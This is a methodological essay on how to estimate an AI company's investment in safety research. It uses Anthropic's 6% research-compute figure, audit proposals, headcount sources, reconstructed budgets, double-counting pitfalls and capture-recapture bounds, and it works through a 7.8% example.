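The company would log every job that runs on its chips, with the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, the dates and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs would also include the code and data. The company would convert chip-hours to a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, so that an hour on an old chip counted for less than one on a new chip. AI models and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into categories. The company would also estimate how much of its compute sat idle because of breakdowns, spare machines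 or new equipment not yet switched on.

An auditor with such a log from 2023 could have calculated the Superalignment team's share of OpenAI's compute, including the effect of old hardware, but still couldn't have determined which reading of the promise OpenAI intended.

Even simple totals need checking, as Dean and Larsen's example of an invented company shows. Its main categories, including 7% for idle chips, add up to only 98%. The remaining 2% is customer use that feeds back into training. The proposal's blog version describes this as part of the 19% for serving customers, but the categories reach 100% only if it is separate. Adding the 2% to research compute lowers safety's share only slightly, from 5.9% to 5.7%, assuming that all of the non-capabilities research is safety research.

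Dean and Larsen want a new disclosure every two weeks, which would end the reliance on one week in July. Each would include the company's methods, an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, which the company would choose at random in proportion to the compute they used. Readers could then judge the classification. Because the sample is small, though, up to 10% of the compute in that category could still be misclassified, at 95% confidence, even if every sampled project looked correctly classified.

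They estimate that, with additional safeguards, an audit could limit error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to mislead the auditor. (This figure is unrelated to Anthropic's 6%.) How much this error would affect an estimate of safety research depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is 6% of each figure, the invented company's 4% for non-capabilities research would lie between 3.8% and 4.2%. If it is 6 percentage points of all compute, that 4% could be anywhere from zero to 10%, while the 64% for capabilities research would lie between 58% and 70%, which is precise enough for many purposes. An audit accurate enough to enforce a limit on capabilities research could therefore still give a poor estimate of safety research. The proposal is also at an early stage, and its authors write that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

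Auditors would not settle what counts as safety work either. The proposed rule counts mixed-purpose work as capabilities, much as Anthropic's does, so an audited figure would also tend to be too low. Westover and Sheffield, who drafted a similar rule, consider it unimportant how the rule classifies work that uses very little compute. That makes sense for slowing AI development, but much of a safety team's effort may go into such work.

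Where a company publishes its figure affects how much readers can trust it. Anthropic first published its 6% in a post on its website. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies first include their figures in the frameworks required by SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and later move them to financial disclosures or another channel where misreporting brings real liability. Dean and Larsen expect that chief executives and boards would then check the numbers more carefully to make sure they weren't lying.

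### METR's access to Anthropic

One recent assessment shows how much of an audit the public might see. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems and their risks, examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The assessment therefore doesn't check the 6% figure, but METR had a high level of access and explains the terms of that access.

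Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't already public. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information. METR could also freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the main estimate, which is that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

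Under these terms, readers can learn what a well-informed outsider concluded but cannot reproduce the reasoning. This matters here because METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different estimate.

An audit of safety compute on similar terms could confirm Anthropic's arithmetic and still leave doubt about whether the company classified its projects correctly. Readers need to know what a project was to judge whether its main purpose was safety, and a company has good commercial reasons to hide the details of mixed-purpose work. Dean and Larsen propose a random sample of only non-capabilities projects, which should contain fewer trade secrets. This avoids part of the problem, but the sample would reveal little about safety work that the company had classified as capabilities.

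An analyst who uses an auditor's conclusion should record in detail what the auditor had access to. METR's earlier review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, is a good model. METR lists the unpublished material it considered, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It also tries to indicate where that material influenced its conclusions.

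Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists evaluators with employee-like access among Amodei's proposed principles for legislation. If Anthropic's outside evaluators confirm the 6%, the analyst should record their finding as a check on the company's estimate rather than a second estimate, since both would rest on the same company logs.

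## Converting estimates to one definition and unit

An analyst can compare a headcount, a share of one week's compute and a half-year budget only after converting them to the same terms. The safest order is to fix the definition of safety work first, then the base, then the date and last the unit, because each conversion discards detail that the earlier ones need. If the analyst starts by converting 100 safety staff to a dollar amount, for instance, they can't later exclude the policy staff, because the total doesn't show which staff it covers.

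### Choosing the definition

A narrow definition covers alignment research, interpretability and dangerous-capability evaluation (testing whether a model could, say, help someone make a biological weapon). Wider definitions add safeguards against misuse, then security to keep outsiders from stealing the models, and then trust and safety and policy. Suppose the invented company with 5,000 employees has 1,000 research staff, including its security engineers, and divides its safety work like this:

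| Definition | Staff added | Total | Share of research staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, interpretability, dangerous-capability evaluation | 60 | 60 | 6% |
| Plus research on safeguards | 40 | 100 | 10% |
| Plus security | 60 | 160 | 16% |
| Plus trust and safety, and policy | 140 | 300 | None |

The last row has no percentage because the 140 people it adds don't work in research, so dividing its total of 300 by the 1,000 research staff would give a misleading 30%. The correct base for the widest definition is all 5,000 employees, which gives 6%, the same percentage as the narrowest definition gives for research staff.

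The worked example uses the definition in the second row, which covers alignment, interpretability, dangerous-capability evaluation and safeguards research when safety is the main purpose. It excludes policy and trust-and-safety work because the base is research and development spending. Security is harder to classify because any company with valuable models would protect them from rivals, even if it cared nothing about safety. An outsider therefore can't easily tell whether safety is the main purpose of that spending. An analyst who includes security should show it as a separate amount.

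Converting a figure from one definition to another requires a breakdown by type of work. McAleese listed technical and governance staff separately, so an analyst can subtract the governance staff. Olson's total of 373 has no published breakdown, so an analyst can't separate out the researchers. The analyst should keep that figure under its original definition and note whether it is too high or too low for the new one, since it may still help set a bound. If the analyst guessed that half of the 373 do research, later readers could mistake the result for Olson's own figure.

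### Who gets the mixed-purpose work

A breakdown by team doesn't settle how to count projects that serve both safety and capability. In November 2026, Westover and Sheffield published the most detailed recent attempt to classify them, designed for limiting how much compute companies use for capabilities. They required that restricting the compute classified as capabilities substantially slow AI progress, that the restriction still work when companies relabel projects to avoid it, and that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

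They point out that one very simple definition would meet all three: counting everything an AI company does as capabilities. But they allow exemptions because these leave companies with compute they can use to improve safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. In effect, a project counts as capabilities unless it fits an exemption, such as the ones for "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development".

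A project to filter hazardous biology out of a model's training data counts as safety work in the worked example because its main purpose is safety. Dean and Larsen use a similar rule but list data filtering among their central examples of capabilities work. Under their rule, the whole project would count as capabilities work if the filter also removed low-quality text and the model improved.

Westover and Sheffield's approach would classify a project as capabilities research when reviewers disagree about it. This suits a limit on capabilities research, but it would make an estimate of safety investment too low, because the errors all run in one direction and don't cancel out. If reviewers disagreed about ten projects of equal size, six of which were really for safety, the estimate would leave out all six.

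The worked example covers all work whose main purpose is safety, so a count that excludes mixed-purpose work is too low for it. Anthropic's figure of 6% of research compute is such a count. If mixed-purpose work done mainly for safety used half as much compute as work that serves only safety, the converted figure would be 9%. Anthropic hasn't published the compute for that mixed-purpose work, and multiplying the 6% by a guess would hide the biggest uncertainty in the converted figure.

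If experts find the exemptions too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the one for narrow safety activities, the one for narrow product development, or both. This fallback shows how far the proposal's purpose is from measuring safety. Without the safety exemption, a company's exempt safety research would fall to zero even if its researchers kept doing the same work.

### Finding the base

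After choosing a definition, the analyst needs the company's total research and development cost, with enough detail to separate staff costs from compute costs. Private companies rarely publish the total or the breakdown, so the analyst needs a reconstructed budget.

Epoch AI broke down Anthropic's 2025 spending using figures from the news site The Information. Anthropic had projected a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, so its expenses were about $9.7 billion. It kept 40% of its revenue as gross margin, the part left after the direct cost of serving customers. The other 60%, or $2.7 billion, went to inference. Training models cost $4.1 billion, which Epoch AI takes to be all of the research compute. That leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else, which Epoch AI could not separate. Epoch AI calls its estimates for Anthropic "somewhat speculative" because the accounting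 isn't always clear from second-hand reports.

The prospectus in Anthropic's October filing should improve on this, though it is preliminary and, according to its cover, may still change. Citing the prospectus, EconoTimes reports compute and infrastructure expenses of $2.334 billion for the first half of 2025 and $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026. If Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion for compute in 2025 is right, the second half cost about $4.5 billion. Compute spending would then have roughly doubled from each half-year to the next, so the $4.5 billion estimate fits between the two figures from the filing.

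EconoTimes gives no amount for safety spending, and neither do the ten main points in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), so the worked example treats it as unreported. This doesn't mean the amount is small. Mowshowitz believes that Anthropic wants to look as much like a normal company as possible to investors, and that the filing plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anyone who repeats the calculation should first search the notes to the accounts for a safety figure, because a reported figure would replace most of what follows.

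The two sets of accounts look like this, in billions of dollars:

| Item | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.5 | 16.286 |
| Total operating costs | 9.7 | 17.0, from revenue plus operating loss |
| All compute | 6.8 | 8.945 |
| Research compute | 4.1 | Not separated |
| Everything except compute | 2.9 | 8.0, by subtraction |
| Research and development expense | Not separated | 9.74, from R&D World's chart |

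Costs other than compute were almost three times as high in six months of 2026 as in all of 2025. Hiring alone is unlikely to explain that. A more likely cause is stock-based pay, meaning shares given to employees as part of their compensation. Epoch AI's spending categories are supposed to include stock pay, but its total for Anthropic starts from a projected loss in EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization), and companies often leave stock pay out of such projections. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 despite an operating loss. Large non-cash costs such as stock pay would explain part of that difference, but so would customers paying in advance.

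An analyst has to decide whether research spending includes stock pay, and apply the same decision to safety staff and other staff. The worked example includes stock pay because companies normally count it in their research and development expense.

Research spending is a better base than total compute for comparing companies because it excludes the cost of serving customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own cloud services, and Anthropic pays for the computing involved, which made up roughly 10% of its compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the equivalent computing at Microsoft. This difference in contracts would make the same safety program a smaller share of total compute at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

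Compute commitments are an even worse base, and they are easy to mistake for compute used because both appear in the same filing. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, which is about 45 years of compute at its early 2026 rate. Most of that money will pay for chips that Anthropic doesn't have yet. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such deal, a five-year lease of AI chips designed by Google. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys the equipment, and they release the money in about 16 stages as the machines arrive. From this deal, only the cost of the machines Anthropic was already using for research counts toward its research spending in mid-2026, not the loan or the full value of the lease.

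If safety used 6% of research compute in the first half of 2026, it cost very roughly $320 million, or 0.04% of the $800 billion. Counting only the chips a company owns would mislead in the opposite direction, because cloud companies own virtually all of the chips Anthropic uses.

### Matching the dates

An analyst who has totals for two periods can estimate the rate of spending at a date between them. Epoch AI did this for the end of 2024 using Anthropic's cloud spending, which was $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Steady exponential growth would mean an annual rate of about $4 billion at that date, and other plausible growth curves give rates from $2.5 billion to $5 billion. An analyst with only one total has to assume a growth rate and should record that assumption.

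The dates matter a lot in the worked example because Anthropic's compute spending was rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites a report that this spending would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. The total, about $9 billion, is close to the figure in the prospectus. You's figure for the third quarter is nearly $10 billion. If spending rose smoothly, Anthropic was spending about $8 billion a quarter during the July week covered by its compute disclosure, nearly twice its quarterly average for the first half of the year.

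If safety had taken a constant 6% of all Anthropic's compute spending, it would have cost $180 million in the first quarter. An analyst who divided that by the third quarter's $10 billion in compute spending would get 1.8%, and might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had cut safety's share by more than two-thirds.

Headcounts pose the same problem. *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* put Anthropic's workforce at about 1,500 in March 2026. As a rough check, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists revenue of roughly $14 million per employee in May. At that ratio, Anthropic's annualized revenue of $30 billion at the end of March would imply about 2,100 employees, and the $45 billion it was reportedly approaching by May would imply about 3,200. A safety staff of 80 would be 5.3% of the smallest workforce and 2.5% of the largest. A headcount from the filing, with its date, should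 replace all three estimates.

When the figures can't come from the same date, applying a share to a different date is safer than applying an amount of money. A share stays the same if safety and everything else grow equally fast, whereas an amount is out of date within weeks. The worked example therefore applies the July percentage to research spending for January to June, instead of dividing an estimate of safety's July cost by the earlier budget.

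Shares can also go out of date. In 2025, inference cost Anthropic 60% of its revenue. Applying that percentage to revenue from the first half of 2026 gives $9.8 billion, more than Anthropic spent on all of its compute, including research, so its margin must have risen sharply. Checking an estimate against a total it can't exceed takes a minute and will catch some of the worst errors.

### Converting people and chips into money

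Staff counts and compute shares can now go into a single formula. Let W be the cost of research staff and K the cost of research compute, so that research spending is W + K. Let h be the share of staff cost that goes to safety, and c the share of compute cost. Safety spending is then hW + cK. Dividing by W + K, and writing w for the staff part of research cost, W ÷ (W + K), gives safety's share of research spending:

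s = w·h + (1 − w)·c

Research also has other costs, such as training data and offices. If safety's share of these costs equals its share of the rest, leaving them out doesn't change s. The worked example instead includes them in staff costs, because the accounts don't list them separately.

Finding w requires knowing how much of the $8.945 billion for compute went to research. The table shows what different answers would imply. Its last column treats compute as the only direct cost of serving customers.

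| Research share of compute | Research compute | Rest of research expense | w | Implied gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4.5 billion | $5.3 billion | 54% | 73% |
| 60% | $5.4 billion | $4.4 billion | 45% | 78% |
| 70% | $6.3 billion | $3.5 billion | 36% | 84% |
| 80% | $7.2 billion | $2.6 billion | 27% | 89% |

Epoch AI's figures for 2025 give a research share of 60%. The worked example also uses 60% for 2026, partly because the higher percentages would require margins to rise very quickly from 40% to well above 80%. With a 60% share, w is 45%.

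This may be too high as a measure of pay. Even if all 2,300 employees, including sales staff, worked in research, $4.4 billion comes to $1.9 million each for six months. Either stock pay was very large or much of the money went on something other than staff. The staff share was also lower at MiniMax and Z.ai, the two developers that listed in Hong Kong. Even if all their employees worked in research, staff made up about 25% of the combined cost of staff and research compute at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai.

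The compute input, c, comes from Anthropic's disclosure. The staff input, h, is the weakest because no source reports it. McAleese counted 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic in 2025. Doubling that number to allow for growth and for the people his rule left out gives 80. If half of Anthropic's 1,500 employees in March 2026 worked in research and development, 80 people would be about 11% of them, rounded to 10% in the worked example.

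| Input | Value | Source | What is assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development expense | $9.74 billion | R&D World | Nothing further |
| Compute and infrastructure expense | $8.945 billion | EconoTimes, from the prospectus | Nothing further |
| Research share of compute | 60% | Epoch AI, for 2025 | That it held in 2026 |
| w | 45% | Calculated from the three rows above | That all research cost except compute is staff cost |
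| c | 6% | EconoTimes, from Anthropic's disclosure | That July was typical, that cost follows use and that M is zero |
| h | 10% | None | The whole value |

Putting these into the formula gives:

s = 0.45 × 0.10 + 0.55 × 0.06 = 0.078

With these inputs, safety accounted for about 7.8% of Anthropic's research and development spending in the first half of 2026, or roughly $760 million. Staff account for 4.5 of those 7.8 percentage points, so more than half of the estimate depends on the one input that has no source. The estimate only illustrates the method until the assumed values have proper ranges.

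The formula also shows that looking for Anthropic's research headcount is more useful than refining the estimate of the compute split. Lowering w from 45% to 27%, near the values for the Hong Kong companies, reduces s only from 7.8% to 7.1%, because w sets the weights in an average of h and c, which are close together here. Raising h by 10 points adds 4.5 points to s.

h is a share of cost, so a share of headcount can replace it only if safety staff earn about as much as other researchers. Suppose the invented company pays its 1,000 researchers $2 million each and its other 4,000 employees $500,000 each. Average pay is then $800,000, and multiplying that by the 100 safety researchers gives $80 million, or 4% of the $2 billion research payroll. The true figure is $200 million, or 10%. The error comes from using the company's average pay for safety staff but researchers' actual pay for the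 research payroll.

Pay differences within the research staff also affect the conversion. If capabilities researchers earned twice as much as safety researchers, safety researchers who made up 10% of the research staff would account for only 5.3% of the research payroll. Capabilities researchers could plausibly earn somewhat more because companies compete for people who can train frontier models, but safety researchers could earn more if they joined earlier and hold more valuable shares. Without pay data, the analyst should assume equal pay and state that assumption.

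Chip prices also vary. Anthropic rents Nvidia chips as well as Amazon's and Google's own, which tend to be cheaper, and Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may be paying a large premium for a data center it rents from xAI. If safety jobs ran on chips that cost $1.50 for a standard hour of computing, compared with an average of $1.95 for all research, then 6% of the computing would account for 4.6% of the cost.

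Two AI companies' total spending on computing can differ much more than their computing capacity. OpenAI estimates that at the end of 2025, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's data center capacity, measured by electrical power. But Anthropic spent only about 42% as much on cloud computing over the year. Epoch AI's possible explanations for the gap include Anthropic's cheaper chips, growth late in the year and differences in accounting. Converting Anthropic's computing into dollars at OpenAI's average cost would therefore probably overstate its spending by a lot.

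## Finding copies and double counting

Once figures share a definition and a unit, an analyst can add and compare them, but may count some things twice. Counting the same researcher or dollar twice makes the total too high, which the analyst can correct by subtracting the duplicate. Counting the same source twice may not change the total, but makes it look better supported than it is. The analyst should then be less confident in the number, though it may still be right.

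### The same people in two places

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* listed Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, twice in its table of technical safety organizations, with 10 and 40 full-time equivalents. A reader noticed this and asked whether one row was for the core team and the other for hackathon volunteers. McAleese replied that it was probably a mistake and promised to remove the duplicate.

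Two versions of the post are now online. One gives 620 active technical researchers and the other 604. Removing a row of 10 or 40 can't explain a difference of 16, so it is worth adding up the rows:

| | Older version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Apart Research | 10 + 40 | 30 |
| Sum of all rows | 649 | 629 |
| Total printed under the table | 645 | 645 |
| Staff of organizations that had closed | 25 | 25 |
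| Active researchers, from the rows | 624 | 604 |
| Active researchers, as stated in the post | 620 | 604 |

McAleese replaced both rows with a single row of 30, which lowers the total by 20, or about 3%. The stated total fell by only 16 because an addition error had made the older one 4 too low. The correction doesn't change Anthropic's count of 40 researchers. However, the old total of 645 is still printed under the corrected table, so anyone who copies it repeats the double counting.

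Duplicates are harder to spot when the same person appears under different headings. McAleese's 2022 count had entries for organizations and a separate entry for authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. A commenter checked eight of the top authors, found that most already belonged to an organization, and judged that McAleese had counted four or five of them twice. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted in roughly the previous six months and replaced the entry with one called "Other", which covered about 80 people, including independent researchers and people in training programs.

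The 2025 tables may contain a similar overlap, though only a list of names could confirm it or rule it out. Epoch AI has 5 people in the technical table and 20 in the non-technical one, and the UK AI Security Institute has 50 and 25. If McAleese divided each organization's staff between the tables, there is no double counting, but if Epoch AI's 20 includes its technical staff, he counted 5 people twice.

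### What the overlap between two lists reveals

Suppose one list names 120 safety staff at a company and another names 90. The number of different people is the sum of the two lists minus the number of people on both. If the analyst can't match the names, the overlap could be anywhere from zero to 90, so the lists contain between 120 and 210 people. If 60 names match, they contain 150.

The range of possible combined totals is narrow when one list is short. McAleese counted 25 research and governance staff at OpenAI, and Mentat reported about 200 safety staff. If both lists described the same date, they would cover about 200 to 225 people, depending on how much they overlap, so matching the names would change the total little.

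The overlap also gives a clue to how many people both lists missed. In the invented case, the first list includes 60 of the 90 people on the second, or two-thirds. If it also includes two-thirds of all safety staff, its 120 names imply a total of 180:

120 × 90 ÷ 60 = 180

That would leave 30 people on neither list. This method is known as capture-recapture, because ecologists use it to estimate animal populations from how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026), in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*, list its four assumptions:

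- The population stays the same between the two lists.
- Everyone has the same chance of appearing on a given list.
- Appearing on one list doesn't affect the chance of appearing on the other.
- The analyst matches names without errors.

They add that equal chances and independence rarely hold for human populations. Safety staff are a good example. If the first list comes from LinkedIn and the second from the authors of published papers, a researcher with a public profile and many papers will probably be on both. An engineer who avoids publicity may be on neither. The table shows a company with 300 safety staff that would produce exactly the same lists:

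| Group | True number | First list | Second list | Both lists | Formula's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible staff | 100 | 80 | 70 | 56 | 100 |
| Less visible staff | 200 | 40 | 20 | 4 | 200 |
| Everyone | 300 | 120 | 90 | 60 | 180 |

The first list includes only 40% of the staff but two-thirds of the people on the second list, because both lists favor the same visible people. The formula therefore undercounts the 300 staff by 120.

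Applying the formula to each group separately gives the right answer here. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* describes a similar approach, with separate estimates where the lists differed by characteristics such as age or region. But an analyst would need to know who belongs in which group. The estimate for less visible staff also rests on only four matches, and it would be 267 with three or 160 with five.

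Other mistakes make the estimate too high. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities*, a study in Cambodia, warns that missed matches and movement in or out of the area both have this effect. If different spellings hid 10 of the 60 matches in the invented case, the two lists together would seem to contain 160 people and the formula would give 216. Hiring and departures between the two dates would also inflate the result, so lists of Anthropic's staff made six months apart would be a poor basis for the calculation.

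A third list helps detect dependence. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, since two lists alone can't show whether they are independent. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* estimated breast cancer cases from three sources, and the three possible pairs gave 958, 814 and 766. It found that the pair that gave 958 was dependent. Merging those two sources into one list gave an estimate of 803.

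Neither McAleese nor Olson published names, so nobody can apply the formula to their counts of Anthropic's staff. An estimate based on two lists compiled from public profiles and papers will probably be too low, unless enough missed matches between the lists offset the error.

### Grants that appear in several budgets

Money can appear in several budgets as it moves between organizations. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a $7.5 million grant (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the fund's total at £27 million, including OpenAI's contribution. The first grants go to 60 projects, including work at the nonprofit LawZero and by researchers at Yale, MIT and Stanford.

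An analyst could find OpenAI's £5.6 million in its own announcement, the £27 million total in the fund's announcement, and eventually the same £27 million in the accounts of the researchers who receive it. Adding these figures gives £59.6 million, which is more than twice the amount available and counts OpenAI's money three times.

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international guide to measuring research spending, avoids double counting by basing totals on reports from whoever performs the research. The performer knows how it used the money, when the work took place and who paid for it directly. The manual puts payments for research done elsewhere in a separate category, so the grant doesn't count toward the research OpenAI performs but still appears in the record of what it funds.

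An analyst can also count by funder to measure how much companies contribute, as long as that total isn't added to a count by performer. The two totals often differ even when neither contains a mistake. For example, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, gave a research center an $11 million grant in 2021 for five years of work. A count by funder could include the full amount in 2021, while a count by performer would spread it over the years of work, averaging $2.2 million a year. The OECD recommends reporting such differences along with their known causes.

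Money that passes through an intermediary can also be counted twice. About half of the money in the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants, came from Open Philanthropy. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese therefore left grants to that fund out of Open Philanthropy's total.

Gifts of computing are harder to value. According to Stan (2026), *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, the UK government is putting £100 million into an AI biosecurity laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in credits and model access. Suppose the laboratory uses credits with a list price of £10 million, and the computing costs the companies £3 million. The laboratory might report £10 million of research resources while the companies report £3 million of safety spending. Both figures are valuations of the same gift, so adding them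 would count it twice. The £200 million is also a maximum, so counting all of it now would include credits the laboratory may never use.

For the worked question, the performer rule means counting safety work done inside Anthropic. Its research expense might include some work done elsewhere, since the OECD notes that company accounts often combine internal research with research bought from others. The grants are too small to matter much. Anthropic was one of several backers when the Alignment Project launched with just over £15 million. Even if Anthropic had provided all of that, its contribution would have been about $20 million, or 0.2% of the $9.74 billion it spent on research and development in half a year.

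People who work for one organization inside another can also be counted twice. Under the OECD's rule, a company reports the cost of outside specialists who join its own project and work under its management, and their employer doesn't. If they carry out a separate research project for the company, their employer reports it. An outside evaluator working inside Anthropic on one of its safety projects could therefore count toward Anthropic's total, while METR's independent assessment belongs in METR's. Work can also be missed. If a contractor regards its work as a routine service and the company regards it as outside research, neither will include it in the research it performs.

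### Projects and compute inside one company

Two teams in the same company may claim the same mixed-purpose project. If a company has 1,000 research staff but its teams report a total of 1,060 full-time equivalents, they have overcounted by at least 60. The analyst should list each project once and classify it by its main purpose, even if both teams contributed.

Shared equipment needs a different rule because a cluster of chips has no main purpose. The OECD suggests splitting the cost according to use, measured by something such as the number of people using the equipment or the time they spend on it. For compute, logged chip-hours are a better measure than the number of users, since one training run can use more chip-hours than dozens of small experiments.

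Compute is also easy to count twice when converting staff numbers into money. Suppose the company spends $2 billion on its research staff and $3 billion on research compute. Its research budget is $5 billion, or $5 million per researcher. An analyst might multiply that by the 100 safety researchers to get $500 million, then add safety's 6% of compute, or $180 million, for a total of $680 million. But the $5 million per researcher already includes compute. The correct calculation uses pay alone:

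$200 million + $180 million = $380 million

Safety's share is therefore 7.6% of the research budget instead of 13.6%.

If a company buys $1 billion of chips and writes off their cost over five years, adding the purchase price to the yearly depreciation counts the chips twice. The OECD counts the purchase and excludes the depreciation. Company accounts normally spread the cost through depreciation, so an analyst who starts from them should leave out the purchase price.

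### Testing whether two figures share an origin

Several news outlets reported that safety used 6% of Anthropic's research compute, all relying on Anthropic for the figure. The copying is obvious in that case, but figures are often repeated without naming the original source.

Matching numbers are the first thing to check. Two people counting separately would be unlikely to arrive at exactly 373 safety staff, so an article with that number probably took it from Olson. A shared round number, such as 200, is much weaker evidence of copying. The evidence is stronger when two sources share a mistake. For example, anyone who gives McAleese's total as 620 almost certainly used the older version of his post, because that total results from both the duplicated row and the addition error.

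The same figure can look different after it is converted to another currency or denominator. OpenAI's $7.5 million and the fund's £5.6 million are the same grant, and a share of research compute can reappear as a smaller share of total compute. Dividing one figure by the other may give a familiar ratio, such as an exchange rate or research's share of total compute.

The next step is to follow each citation back to the earliest source with its own evidence. A commenter on McAleese's 2022 post did this for two estimates of about 300 people working on AI safety, one from the careers organization 80,000 Hours and the other in an introduction to effective altruism. As far as the commenter could tell, 80,000 Hours relied only on a database called AI Watch, which the introduction also cited, along with other sources. The database was missing several well-known researchers, so both estimates could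 be too low for the same reason. When a figure has no citation, the analyst shouldn't assume that it is independent.

A figure can't come from a source published after it, but one that appears days after a company's announcement may well be copied from it. The period the data covers is often stronger evidence than the publication date. For example, any compute figure for July 13 to 20 probably comes from Anthropic's disclosure.

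Anonymous witnesses are the hardest to check. If Kahn's article on OpenAI's promise had six sources and the New Yorker's had eight (an invented number), the two articles together would rest on between 8 and 14 different people. Comparing the witnesses' jobs, departure dates and knowledge of particular meetings may narrow this range. Reporters might also be willing to say whether their sources overlap without identifying anyone. Until there is evidence either way, the cautious assumption is that everyone in the smaller group is also in the larger one.

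Two sources can also make the same error without one copying the other. McAleese used Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, to help find organizations, then visited their websites himself. Another analyst who started with the same tool would probably miss some of the same organizations.

### How much a group of dependent sources is worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, *n* sources are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation *ρ* between its errors. Their average is then as precise as the average of this many independent sources:

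n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, ten sources are worth 2.7 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3. This fits a rule of thumb from an article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, that ten similar experts may provide as much information as two or three independent ones. According to the article, close agreement among similar experts can also make the uncertainty look smaller than it is.

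Nobody knows the correlation between sources like Kahn's witnesses, so the formula mainly shows how quickly extra sources lose their value. In practice, the analyst should group dependent sources and take one estimate from each group, preferably from the source closest to the evidence. If three articles repeat a 6% estimate and an independent study finds 12%, averaging all four gives 7.5%, but averaging the two original estimates gives 9%.

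Copies can still be useful for details that other reports leave out. Some sources combine shared evidence with new evidence. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) analyzes this problem for experts whose opinions overlap. If two analysts start from Anthropic's 6% and make separate guesses about mixed-purpose work, they provide one measurement and two guesses. When it is unclear whether two sources are dependent, it is best to do the calculation twice, once assuming they are dependent and once assuming they are independent, and report the wider range.

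Grouping the main figures for the worked question by origin leaves much less evidence than the number of articles suggests:

| Origin | Figures that depend on it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute disclosure | 6% of research compute, in every report that repeats it | One estimate of safety's share of compute |
| McAleese's 2025 count | 40 researchers, 2.7% of employees, the doubled figure of 80 | One estimate of Anthropic's safety researchers |
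| Olson's 2026 count | 373 staff, 3.4% of employees, the remainder of about 170 | One estimate for four companies combined |
| Anthropic's prospectus | Compute expense, revenue and operating loss | One set of accounts, with no safety figure |

The worked example uses 10% as safety's share of staff cost. That figure is also based on McAleese's count of 40, so comparing it with his count would not be an independent check. Olson's count could provide one, but only with a separate figure for Anthropic's researchers.

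## Setting bounds when sources disagree

The 7.8% estimate for Anthropic assumes that none of the company's mixed-purpose compute went mainly to safety. Another analyst could assume that this compute added a further 6% of research compute to the safety total, as much as the work Anthropic counted as purely safety, and would get 11.1%. Neither analyst has evidence about the mixed-purpose work, so the gap comes entirely from their assumptions. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) calls such contradictory predictions "dueling certitudes".

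With the other inputs unchanged, the two analysts could still agree that safety's share was at least 7.8%, because mixed-purpose compute can't be less than zero. This lower bound is less informative than an exact figure but much easier to defend, because an analyst who claimed exactly 7.8% would have to show that mixed-purpose compute was zero.

Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has developed this approach since 1989 under the name partial identification. A quantity is partially identified when the data and the stated assumptions rule out some values but leave more than one. The review *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes a procedure in which the analyst starts with the set of values that the data alone allow, then strengthens the assumptions. This may eventually narrow the set to a single number, but the purpose is to show how much of the answer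 comes from the data and how much from the assumptions. Using the data alone means making no assumptions about the missing part, though the analyst still has to assume that the records are accurate. *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski 2003) points out that inference always requires some assumptions.
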